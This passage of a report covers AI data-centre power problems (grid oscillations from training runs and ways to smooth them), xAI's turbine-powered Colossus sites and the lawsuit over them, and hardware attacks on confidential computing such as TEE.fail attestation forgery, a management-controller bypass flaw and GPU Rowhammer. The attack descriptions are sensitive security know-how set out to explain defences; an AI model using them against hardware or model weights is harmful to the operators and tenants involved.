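Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, simulated the western US grid and found that the severity of the oscillations depends on the frequency of the power swings and on where the data centre connects. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also models several data centres at once, both in and out of step. Four sites with power swings of 25 MW each would produce a combined swing of 100 MW if they were exactly in step, but typically about 50 MW if their timing were unrelated, as would be expected for different companies' training runs.

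### What instruments have recorded

*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* and Song and colleagues list five oscillations that instruments have recorded at or near data centres.

| Where and when | What instruments recorded | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Dominion's grid, over about a year | A repeating pattern at about 0.4 Hz | Computing work |
| Dominion's grid, June 2022 | An oscillation near 14.7 Hz for about two hours | UPS units |
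| A Meta facility, 2017 | 11 Hz, with components at 49 and 71 Hz | Server power supplies interacting with the building's wiring |
| Midwestern US, 2023 | Pulses once a second that set off an 11 Hz oscillation in the grid | Power electronics switching by mistake |
| Texas, October 2024 | 23 Hz, with swings of up to 50 MW | Server power supplies with old firmware |

Only the first came from the computing itself. Dominion's engineers at first thought the 0.4 Hz pattern was a stability problem. It would fit a training run with 2.5-second iterations, but the frequency alone isn't enough to identify the job.

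The other four came from power equipment and could have happened in a data centre that did no AI work. A server's power supply keeps its output steady by drawing more current when the voltage falls, which can push the voltage down further. If its controls react at the wrong speed, the equipment feeds an oscillation instead of damping it. In the Meta facility, power rose and fell 11 times a second on a 60 Hz supply, which explains the other two components, at 49 Hz (60 − 11) and 71 Hz (60 + 11).

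Operators have to fix faults like these in the equipment's firmware or settings, and smoother training would not remove them. But regular pulses can make them worse. In the 2022 event, a brief voltage dip once a second disturbed the UPS units until their controls began to oscillate on their own. Pulses from a training run might have the same effect.

Neither review lists a case in which a training run drove a grid or a turbine shaft into resonance. Choukse and colleagues write that several utilities have documented the effects of synchronised computing, but they cite a NERC document from 2019, before the largest AI clusters existed. Some cases may have gone unnoticed, because many grid instruments take only 30 or 60 readings a second, too few to capture the faster oscillations.

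Training iterations alone are unlikely to damage shafts. If an iteration takes two seconds, the 40th harmonic is the first to reach 20 Hz, and in the 100,000-chip example its amplitude is at most about 1 MW. Server power supplies also take roughly 50 milliseconds to adjust their draw from the grid, which weakens the fast harmonics further. The slow oscillations between regions are a more plausible danger, because the power swings from training are largest at those frequencies.

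Some utilities already limit these power swings. Southern Company, which supplies electricity in the south-eastern United States, caps the oscillations from a large site at 10 MW between 0.1 and 5 Hz and at 2.5 MW between 5 and 55 Hz. If Southern Company measures amplitude as Chaudhary and colleagues do, an H100 cluster with no smoothing could have only about 40,000 chips and stay within these limits. *EasyRider* reports that some new data centre projects have been refused because of the instability that training can cause, and for developers, losing a grid connection is a more immediate risk than damaging a turbine.

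### Keeping the chips busy

One way to prevent the dips is to give the chips filler calculations whenever they would otherwise pause. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that checks each chip's activity every millisecond. When activity drops, Firefly makes the chip multiply matrices until the real work resumes. Firefly slowed training by less than 5%, but the constant checking used many ordinary processor cores. A fault in Firefly could also crash the training job, because both share the same part of the chip's software.

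Meta has used a simpler version on a 150 MW cluster of 83,000 GB200 chips. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes filler that runs constantly and backs off when its own instructions slow down, a sign that the training job needs the chip. The filler can use nearly 800 W per chip. It slowed training by less than 3%, and the training pulses disappeared from the cluster's power record. This is the most convincing test of any of the remedies because Meta ran it on a real cluster at full scale.

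Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes another filler program. Oracle chose it partly because the program could be installed quickly on machines the company already owned.

Filler wastes electricity. If each of Meta's chips used 800 W for filler a fifth of the time, the average would be 160 W per chip, or about 13 MW across the cluster. Filler may also fail when it is most needed. The fastest drop in the 40 MW record followed a fault, and a fault that stops a training job may also stop the filler.

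NVIDIA has built similar controls into the GB200. The operator sets how fast a chip's power use can rise and fall, the minimum power it uses, and how long it holds that minimum after work stops. The chip's own controller reacts faster than separate software, and a cloud company can change the settings without its customer's help. Choukse and colleagues tested the feature on real chips, but with an artificial load that switched on and off. They only simulated its effect on a real training pattern, and in that simulation a minimum of 90% of full power increased energy use by 10.5%.

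The minimum power draw cannot go above 90%, and brief peaks can reach 110%, so a 100 MW job could still swing by 20 MW. If a utility allowed swings of only 10 MW, the operator would have to reduce them further.

The feature also wears out with use. Choukse and colleagues, some of whom work for NVIDIA, call its expected life reasonable compared with the five years a chip usually lasts. Oracle, which is promoting its own software, says the smoothing features in some newer NVIDIA racks last only one to two years, depending on use. They may be describing different hardware, since NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a later rack that adds energy storage, in the form of capacitors, to the power limits and filler work. The capacitors can cover swings of up to about 60 milliseconds, and filler work or power limits must handle longer ones.

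### Storing energy instead

A battery can charge while the chips pause and discharge when they start again, so it wastes much less energy than filler. It can also reduce a site's peak power demand. The cluster in the worked example peaks at 77.8 MW but averages about 64.5 MW, so perfect storage would cut the peak by 17%.

The EasyRider prototype is a 10 kW unit that sits between a rack and its power supply. Capacitors and coils filter out the fastest changes, and a lithium battery handles the slower ones. When the rack's current *i*_R changes, the battery supplies a current *i*_B that at first cancels the change and then fades:

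d*i*_B/d*t* + β*i*_B + d*i*_R/d*t* = 0.

The constant β sets how quickly a change in the rack's demand reaches the grid. The prototype uses 0.1 per second, which spreads a sudden drop over about 30 seconds. For a swing that repeats at frequency *f*, a fraction β/√(β² + (2π*f*)²) reaches the grid. At 0.6 Hz that fraction is 2.7%, which would reduce the 25 MW push in the example to about 0.7 MW, far below Southern Company's cap.

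The battery must deliver a lot of power but needs to store very little energy. If a rack's demand suddenly falls by 80%, the battery absorbs as much energy as the rack would use at full power in 0.8/β, or eight seconds. For the prototype, that is 22 watt-hours, about 0.3% of the battery's capacity. Such shallow cycles cause little wear. In an ageing model, the battery lasted about 60 years with one recorded training pattern and about ten with a harsher one.

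*Active Filter Design* describes the electronics of what appears to be the same prototype. Analogue circuits measure the rack's current and control the battery directly, so the smoothing does not depend on software detecting a change quickly enough. When Jensen and colleagues applied the method to the 40 MW record, the fastest change in power fell from 193.7 to 2 MW per second, but the hardware they have built handles only 10 kW.

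*EasyRider* tested the prototype with a published training pattern and with power measurements from an old server with two graphics chips. The prototype used 19% less energy than filler software, but much of the difference came from the filler's warm-up period. That period would matter much less in a run lasting weeks, so the saving on a large cluster might be considerably smaller.

The parts cost $3,500, or $0.35 per watt. For a 150 MW cluster like Meta's, they would cost about $52 million, excluding installation. Filler that slowed the same cluster by 3% would cost about $9 million a month at the revenue rate used earlier, plus roughly $1 million a month for 13 MW of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The batteries would pay for themselves in about five months, or about 13 months if the slowdown were only 1%. Filler is still the quicker fix for an existing cluster, but batteries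 look better for a new one if the prototype's results hold at full scale.

Some operators may prefer one large battery where the site meets the grid, and xAI has installed large batteries in Memphis. A site battery needs no changes to the racks and may help the site stay connected during a voltage dip. But the wiring and UPS units inside the site still have to carry the swings, and if the battery fails, all of the swings reach the grid at once. Jensen and colleagues raise these objections to argue for their own design, but Choukse and colleagues also prefer storage in the racks, with site batteries as an addition for the largest clusters. Most tests of site batteries for smoothing these swings have been simulations. Rack batteries, however, bring a possible source of fire closer to the servers.

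Choukse and colleagues recommend using rack storage for the regular swings and the chip's own limits for starting and stopping, because storage large enough for these rarer changes would be expensive and mostly idle. This argument is stronger against capacitors than against batteries, because even if a utility required power to change ten times more slowly than the prototype allows, an 80% drop in power would use only about 3% of the prototype's battery.

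They also propose a system that monitors for dangerous frequencies and steps in if the smoothing fails. It would slow the training job first and disconnect equipment only as a last resort. Disconnecting a whole campus would stop the oscillation, but it would also cause a sudden loss of demand like the one in Virginia.

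## Colossus in Memphis: generating power on site

Colossus 2 in Memphis runs on gas turbines all the time, whereas most data centres keep generators for emergencies. In May 2026 it had no grid connection. xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded and SpaceX bought in February 2026, generates its own power because utilities had told Musk's team that a connection would take years. Grid faults cannot interrupt Colossus 2, but it depends entirely on one gas-fired plant, which a federal lawsuit could shut down.

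### How xAI powered the two sites

xAI first built Colossus 1, in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by an energy-data firm, reports that mobile generators arrived in June 2024 and the first chips were running by September. A grid connection in PJM's territory can take more than five years. At the peak, 35 gas turbines stood on the site, although the permit it later received covers only 15. By May 2026 the grid could supply about 300 MW, and xAI had cut the turbines to 12, with a combined output of about 198 MW.

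Colossus 1 also has large Tesla batteries, but Cleanview's figures for them are inconsistent. Its satellite analysis lists 119 units with 120 MW of output (about 1 MW per unit), while its timeline lists 168 units with 324 MW (almost 2 MW per unit). Even 324 MW would not power the whole site, which can draw about 500 MW.

For Colossus 2, xAI bought an old power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, and sends the electricity across the state line to Memphis. Epoch AI suggests xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval. On 29 July 2025, the state's environmental regulator agreed that the turbines at the site needed no air permit, because they would stay on trailers and each would leave within twelve months. The number of turbines then grew quickly.

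| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Capacity | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 18 | 354 to 400 MW | xAI's consultant |
| December 2025 | 27 | 495 MW | xAI's consultant |
| May 2026 | 46 | Not given | State regulator |
| Mid-May 2026 | 59 | About 1,300 MW | Cleanview, from satellite images |
| July 2026 | 69 | About 1,775 MW | State regulator |

The consultant's figures come from the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), and the regulator's come from Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. The regulator counted 60 turbines in June, so Cleanview's higher figure for May may have been more up to date.

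In March 2026 Mississippi approved a permanent plant of 41 other turbines, with a total capacity of about 1,200 MW. At least 27 of them were under construction in July. Musk has also confirmed an order for five much larger turbines, which would add 1,900 MW.

### What changes when a site makes its own power

The main benefit of generating power on site is speed. Cleanview estimates that an AI data centre earns $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, about half the rate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculated. Even at the lower rate, opening a site the size of Colossus 2 a year early would bring in roughly $10 billion. SpaceX agreed in April 2026 to buy mobile turbines for about $2 billion, so the extra revenue could cover their cost several times over.

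A site without a grid connection also avoids the problems of Northern Virginia. A short circuit on a Memphis power line cannot lower the voltage at Colossus 2, and no grid operator can order the site to cut demand in a shortage.

The drawback of generating power on site is that xAI must balance supply and demand itself. If a large training job crashes at Colossus 2, batteries must absorb the surplus power, because there are no neighbouring grids to take it as there were in Virginia. Otherwise, the turbines may disconnect to prevent damage. The batteries must also smooth out the regular swings in demand that training causes.

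Batteries are also needed to cover a sudden loss of generation. Suppose a 50 MW turbine fails and the others can together raise their output by 0.5 MW per second. They need 100 seconds to fill the gap, and batteries must supply about 0.7 MWh in the meantime. That is very little energy, but the batteries have to deliver 50 MW at the start, which takes 25 to 50 of the Tesla units at 1 to 2 MW each.

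The other turbines can fill the gap only if they are already running below full output, because starting a cold one takes several minutes. On 31 October 2025, a thermal camera showed at least nine of the 18 turbines at Southaven running, so xAI may well have had some in reserve that day.

### How many spare turbines a site needs

Suppose a site needs 12 turbines to run at full power, and each is available 95% of the time, with the rest lost to breakdowns and maintenance. If the turbines fail independently, the chance that at least 12 of *n* are available is

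Σ C(*n*, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(*n*−*k*), summed over *k* from 0 to *n* − 12,

where *k* is the number out of service and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose them.

| Turbines installed | Time at full power | Hours a year below full power |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 54% | About 4,000 |
| 13 | 86% | About 1,200 |
| 14 | 97% | About 260 |
| 15 | 99.5% | About 48 |
| 16 | 99.9% | About 8 |

The first row is less alarming than it looks, because with one turbine out the site still has eleven twelfths of its power and the operator can pause some of the work. A hospital's emergency service or a customer with a strict contract may not accept a pause, but having four spare turbines almost removes the problem.

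The temporary plant at Southaven had far more spare capacity than this by July. If cooling and losses add a quarter to the 946 MW the computers use, Colossus 2 needs about 1,180 MW. The 69 turbines average about 26 MW each, so 46 would be enough, leaving 23 spare. If turbines broke down independently of one another, the site would almost never run short of power.

The permanent plant has much less spare capacity. Its 41 turbines range from 16.5 to 50 MW and add up to about 1,240 MW, only 60 MW more than the estimated load. If each turbine has the same 95% availability, the plant would meet that load about 54% of the time, no more often than 12 turbines with no spares. Gas turbines also produce less power in hot weather, when the site needs the most cooling. Epoch AI expects the computers to need 1,531 MW by early 2027, so xAI will have to keep some temporary turbines, install the larger ones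 it has ordered or get a grid connection.

Each of the larger turbines produces about 380 MW, so a single failure would remove as much power as losing seven or eight of the largest turbines in the permanent plant.

### When the gas stops

All these calculations assume that the turbines have fuel. If the gas supply failed for four days once every ten years, the site would lose an average of 9.6 hours a year, which is more than it would lose to breakdowns in the example with 16 turbines. Adding a seventeenth turbine would not reduce this loss, because a gas failure stops all the turbines at once.

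Texas had such a failure in February 2021. A winter storm froze gas wells and processing equipment, and the state's gas production fell by almost half. ERCOT ordered utilities to cut as much as 20,000 MW of demand, and the cuts lasted nearly three days. FERC and NERC later found that freezing caused about 44% of the power plant failures across the region, and that fuel problems, mostly with gas, caused about 31%. Some of the utilities' cuts also blacked out gas wells and compressors, which reduced the fuel supply further.

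A data centre with its own turbines could therefore lose power in the same storm as the grid, and for the same reasons. In December 2022, extreme cold disabled coal and gas plants belonging to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplies electricity to Memphis, and TVA ordered rolling blackouts for the first time in its history.

Pipeline companies serve customers with firm contracts before those who pay less for interruptible service. A firm contract helps when pipelines are full, but it helps less when gas wells have frozen. Some turbines can burn diesel instead, but at the four kilowatt-hours per litre used earlier, running 1,000 MW for four days would take 24 million litres. Delivering that much would take about 750 road tankers, during a storm that might also close the roads.

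Colossus 1 is less vulnerable to a power failure than Colossus 2 because it has both turbines and the grid. Either could keep part of the site running if the other failed, although a severe winter storm might affect both. Colossus 2 has only the Southaven plant, so damage to the lines from there to Memphis could shut the data centre down even with every turbine running.

### Pollution and noise in Southaven

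The plant stands half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, represents the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, in its lawsuit against xAI. It estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog and irritate the lungs. By October 2026, it estimated that the larger plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and over 400 tons of fine particles a year.

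Taylor Logsdon, who lives nearby with young children, installed three air monitors at her home. A preliminary analysis of four months of readings found fine particles above the federal daily health standard about a third of the time. The monitors can't identify the source, and the area's air was already poor. Its county failed the American Lung Association's ozone grading for 2022 to 2024, before most of these turbines arrived. Comparing readings upwind and downwind of the plant would give a better estimate of how much it adds to the pollution.

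A March 2026 report by the acoustics firm Roland, Woolworth & Associates found that the plant's low-frequency noise could be four to 16 times as loud as the usual background noise in a quiet suburb, depending on distance. Logsdon says the noise keeps her children awake. She and other residents have filed a proposed class action over lost sleep and falling property values.

xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to dismiss several of the residents' claims, which they say rest on "flawed legal theories", according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*. The site also has a $7 million sound wall, though Scientific American's reporter found that it did little to muffle the noise. SpaceXAI, the SpaceX division that now includes xAI, did not answer the magazine's questions. Local officials say the company has promised quieter permanent buildings for the turbines.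 Southaven's mayor expects the project to bring more than 100 jobs and about $60 million in revenue for the city, county and schools.

xAI could have avoided much of the smog-forming pollution. In November 2025 its consultant told the regulator that the smaller turbines had catalysts to remove nitrogen oxides, while the larger ones relied on water injection. Documents that the NAACP cites put the exhaust at 2 parts per million with a catalyst and 25 without one. Fitting catalysts to the larger turbines would have taken time and money, but it would have reduced the harm to residents and weakened the case for a shutdown.

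### The lawsuit

The NAACP sued in April 2026, arguing that the turbines together form a power plant that needs permits under the Clean Air Act. In May it asked the court to stop the turbines while the case continued. xAI argues in its defence that it relied on the regulator's view that the turbines were mobile and temporary.

Both parts of that defence have weakened. The first turbines reached their twelve-month limit in August. On 30 July, Mississippi let 13 of them run until the end of the year because the permanent plant was late. It also agreed a schedule for retiring the others, some of which could stay until July 2027. On 30 October, Judge Debra M. Brown ruled that the turbines did not qualify for an exemption as mobile sources and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

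The federal government has sided with xAI and tried to end the case. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) that the executive branch decides when to enforce federal law and that a shutdown would threaten national security. Judge Brown let the department join the case but ruled on 19 October that the department could not dismiss it, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Later that week, the department filed a new claim asking the court to declare that it has that power, as Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

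Neither October ruling requires xAI to stop running any turbines, and the company can still contest the NAACP's claims. Environmental lawyers have also appealed the permit for the permanent plant.

Fines alone are unlikely to change xAI's plans. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the original 27 turbines as one violation, the fines could reach about $3.4 million a day. That is less than a tenth of what Anthropic has agreed to pay xAI for computing, which averages about $41 million a day.

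An order to stop running the temporary turbines would be far more serious. Spare turbines would not help, because all the temporary turbines depend on the same exemption and one ruling could shut them all down, just as one gas failure could. The judge could instead require catalysts or a gradual shutdown as permanent turbines start up, which would reduce pollution without cutting the power overnight.

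### What a shutdown would do to the tenants

xAI told the court in August that after an abrupt loss of power, "Grok would largely cease to function", Benzinga (2026) reports. Grok is xAI's chatbot. xAI added that other AI services would suffer and that hundreds of millions of users would feel the effects. It has an interest in making a shutdown sound disastrous, but with no grid connection at Colossus 2, the claim is believable. It also shows how much xAI staked on an exemption that a court could reject.

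Anthropic rents about 325,000 chips across the two Memphis sites for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 has a little over 220,000 chips, so even if Anthropic rented all of them, it would still have about 100,000 at Colossus 2, which Cursor and SpaceXAI also use. Cleanview estimates that Colossus 2 has roughly 550,000 chips, so Anthropic would be renting nearly a fifth of them.

Anthropic could move some of that work to other sites, such as New Carlisle, but only as much as the free chips there can handle. A smaller company with all its computing in Memphis might have to stop. Tenants could keep copies elsewhere and agree with the host in advance on whose work stops first in a shortage.

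Anthropic's contract runs until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Anthropic can therefore leave if the legal risk grows, but SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic through Grok, can also take the chips back in three months. Replacing 325,000 chips in that time would be hard because new sites take years to connect.

The Justice Department's strongest evidence of public harm concerns the military. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Grok is one of only three advanced models suitable for critical operations on classified networks. He warned that a shortage of electricity or computing power could prevent the Pentagon from deploying and upgrading Grok. Copies already on classified networks probably run in separate, secure facilities, so a shutdown in Memphis might delay new versions without stopping the current one.

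### Fuel cells and nuclear contracts

Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They emit very little nitrogen oxide and are much quieter than turbines, so they would address most of the complaints from Southaven. Because they come in small modules, one failure removes little power. But they usually cost more than turbines, and most fuel cells at data centres run on pipeline gas, so a winter storm like the one in Texas could stop them too.

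A nuclear reactor holds enough fuel for a year or more, which protects it from a gas shortage. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had closed in 2019. That power will reach Microsoft's data centres through the public grid, so they will still need grid connections and be exposed to voltage dips. Restarting the reactor also takes years, whereas xAI had Colossus 1 running within about four months of the first generators arriving.

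## TEE.fail: what chip security proves when an attacker has the machine

A company that runs its models on someone else's chips, as Anthropic does in Memphis, depends on the owner not to read what they are processing. Chipmakers designed confidential computing to reduce that dependence. The chips encrypt and isolate a program's memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. They also send the program's owner a signed report, called an attestation, on the hardware and software in use. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge an attestation with less than $1,000 of equipment. They named the attack TEE.fail, after the trusted execution environment (TEE), the isolated area where a protected program runs.

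### How attestation works

NVIDIA publishes little about how its GPUs carry out attestation. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the process for the H100 by monitoring its drivers and reading NVIDIA's patents.

At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into fuses in each GPU. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read the key. NVIDIA also signs a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine NVIDIA chip. This check assumes that nobody copied the key at the factory or can extract it later. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* describes a hacker who disturbed a chip's supply voltage to blow some of its fuses and unlock 80 GB of memory. Reading out a secret key is a different task, but someone with physical access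 to a chip can evidently change some of its factory settings.

When the GPU starts, each piece of its firmware, the basic software built into a device, checks the manufacturer's signature on the next before running it. The GPU also measures each piece by recording its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes. This step assumes that the signature checks work. In February 2025, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found that AMD processors used an insecure hash when checking updates to their microcode, the lowest layer of their software. An attacker could therefore load malicious microcode onto a processor that was supposed to be protecting its tenants. Even a correct measurement shows only which firmware is running, and that firmware may have flaws.

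The GPU then combines its secret key with the measurements to create a new key, which it uses to sign a report containing 64 measurement records. The signature can be trusted only if nobody else has the signing key.

Next, the owner's software checks the report. It traces the certificates back to NVIDIA, using its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate in case the machine supplies a fake one. It also checks with NVIDIA whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values, which the owner has to trust NVIDIA to keep correct. Healthy chips can fail this check. NVIDIA permanently disables faulty memory channels in some GPUs, and with certain driver versions this harmless repair caused attestation to fail. If operators see many false alarms like this, they may start to ignore real ones.

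If everything in the chip's report matches what the owner expects, the owner releases the secret, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights. The report does not cover where the chip is or who can open the server, so the owner is assuming that neither matters.

The weights pass through memory attached to the server's main processor before they reach the GPU, so that processor also needs its own protected area and attestation. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. TEE.fail attacked the processor's protections.

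### What the researchers obtained

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe building an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets an observer record the data passing through. An earlier study had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which a dishonest operator already has.

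Intel and AMD servers encrypt data in memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. If a program stores only "yes" or "no" at one address, an observer sees two encrypted values, and learning what one of them means reveals every later answer. TEE.fail recovered secret keys by exploiting this kind of repetition.

The TEE.fail researchers tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 EPYC processors. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), adds the company's fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors to the list.

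The researchers attacked an Intel machine that counted as fully trusted and up to date, and extracted the key that certifies its attestations. They could then sign a report stating that a program on any computer was running inside Intel's protection. They also extracted the signing keys of a program in a protected area of an AMD machine. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the operator's software, but it does not stop someone from reading the encrypted data from the memory's wiring.

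Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the Intel report, they could present a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU. They demonstrated this on two applications, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection. A developer who trusted such a report would have sent its weights to a machine whose operator could read them.

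### Why locks and guards are part of chip security

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, because AMD excludes physical attacks from what SEV-SNP protects against. Intel takes the same position. In a notice about two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) says its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access and does not stop that attacker from altering or replaying data.

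*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, specifically including interposers on memory, and excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks. But it leaves encryption of the server's main memory to the processor makers, whose threat models exclude interposers. Someone who read only NVIDIA's paper would expect a protection that neither Intel nor AMD offers.

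The GPU's own memory is harder to reach because it sits inside the same package as the chip. Gu and colleagues say that opening the package to probe the memory would probably destroy the chip. In eight-GPU Hopper servers running in confidential mode, data travels between the GPUs unencrypted, but NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation encrypts it.

The processor makers' position is reasonable for a data centre whose operator is honest. Attestation and encryption can protect a tenant from an intruder who has taken over the operator's software, while the operator keeps strangers away from the hardware. Chuang and colleagues object that many customers buy the technology because they do not want to trust the operator. Their examples come from cryptocurrency networks, where anyone can join with a server kept at home. AI developers can face the same problem. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises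 protection for model weights on a customer's own premises, where the customer has physical access to the machine and may be the person the developer is worried about.

Operators therefore have to guard the servers. Fitting an interposer means opening a server and removing a memory module, so locked racks, cameras and staff who work in pairs make the attack harder. Tamper-evident seals show afterwards that someone opened a server. Operators can also investigate any server that goes offline unexpectedly before letting it handle secrets again.

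Guards are not enough if the owner's software accepts a report from any up-to-date processor. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to pass off a machine as one in a guarded building. To prevent this, the owner can keep a list of approved processors and refuse all others. Intel suggests that owners show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines. Chuang and colleagues report that several cryptocurrency networks are adopting approved lists or checks that a processor is in a known cloud.

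With these lists, the owner must trust whoever compiled them, and confidential computing was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. This may be acceptable to an American developer renting from a reputable cloud company. The lists would be less useful to a developer at Stargate UAE that feared an order from the host government, because G42 would be vouching for machines that the government could get access to.

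A lasting fix needs new processors. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption in existing ones. An older Intel design for personal computers varied the encryption each time it wrote data, which resisted this kind of attack, but the design protected only up to 512 MB. Intel's server version covers up to 1 TB, about 2,000 times as much and roughly the size of a trillion-parameter model. *TEE Anchor* says that Intel discontinued the older design partly because of performance, and that waiting for a hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

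### Attacks without physical access

Dishonest operators may be able to learn sensitive data without opening the server. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google, which found that a cloud host could infer such data by watching how a protected program uses the processor's shared cache. Intel says programmers can prevent this by following its guidance. This weakness is therefore easier to fix than TEE.fail, although every developer of a protected program has to do the work.

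Outsiders can also attack over a network. Many servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller, which technicians use to restart, update and repair the machine remotely. The controller has its own memory and network connection and works even when the server is off. Nertney and Mandakolathur compare logging in to it with plugging a monitor and keyboard into the server.

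In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in AMI's MegaRAC management-controller firmware. The flaw let anyone who could reach an affected controller over a network bypass its login check. AMI gave it the maximum severity score of 10, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025). On 25 June, CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, warned that attackers were using it. It was the first management-controller flaw on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. CISA's notice did not name the attackers or their victims.

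NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* records a government deadline of 16 July, 127 days after the flaw was disclosed. By then, federal agencies had to apply the vendor's fix or, if there was none, stop using the product. The deadline did not bind private AI companies.

Patching takes time because server makers have to adapt AMI's fix to their own products before operators can install it. GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns* reports that many companies were still waiting for complete patches when CISA issued its warning. Until they could install the patches, the best protection was to keep the controllers on a separate, closely guarded network. Censys, which scans the internet for exposed equipment, found that some operators had left the controllers' login pages open to the public.

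An interposer attack requires physical access and compromises one server, whereas a controller flaw could let a single intruder take over every server on the management network from another country. GPUs in confidential mode block the controller from reading a tenant's data and give it only basic information about the card's health. But confidential computing does not protect against loss of service, and the controller can still switch the server off. An intruder who switched off a whole hall would interrupt its training runs and remove its load from the grid, as the data centres in Virginia removed theirs.

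### Flipping bits in GPU memory

The attacker may also be another customer on the same machine. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads parts of memory so often that it disturbs neighbouring cells and flips bits it has no permission to change. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this on an NVIDIA GPU, as described in *GPUHammer*. They flipped up to eight bits on an RTX A6000 workstation card and used such flips to reduce the accuracy of AI models by up to 80%.

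Changing a few bits can badly damage a model because some bits affect a weight's value far more than others. In a common 16-bit number format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.01 into about 655. But a collapse in accuracy would be hard to miss, and breaking a model this way is much easier than making it misbehave in a chosen way.

NVIDIA recommended switching on error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to repair a single flipped bit. Since then, *GPUBreach* (2026) has described using bit flips to gain control of a GPU's memory, secretly change the code running there and then take over the server's main processor. In August 2026, four University of Toronto researchers published an attack that works even with error correction switched on, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. If three bits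 flip together, error correction can change the data to the wrong value.

*GPUThor* (2026) assumes an attacker who can run ordinary programs on the card, as a cloud customer can. On an A6000 with error correction, the attack forced a reset about every two hours, and within a day the card flagged itself for replacement, according to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026). Each reset stops every program on the card, so monitoring for unexplained resets and memory errors would probably reveal the attack, though perhaps only after it had succeeded.

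No complete fix existed when the attack became public. OSG (2026), which runs a shared computing network for scientists, passed on NVIDIA's advice to combine error correction with controls on which parts of the server's memory the GPU can reach. NVIDIA says these controls can block or greatly limit a takeover of the server. *GPUBreach* reports a takeover despite them and attributes it to the trust that NVIDIA's driver places in the GPU. The controls are still worth using, but it would be safer not to share an affected card with strangers.

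GPUThor showed bit flips on four workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. The H100 uses a different type of memory, stacked inside the chip's package, so the results do not carry over directly to the largest AI sites. Gu and colleagues found smaller leaks in the H100, none of which revealed a model's weights. Commands to the GPU were encrypted, but details such as their status were not, so a compromised host could track the commands and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop some. In confidential mode, 1,042 of the GPU's roughly 4.2 million register fields still returned values to the host, and NVIDIA has not published what most of them do.

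### Tampering before delivery

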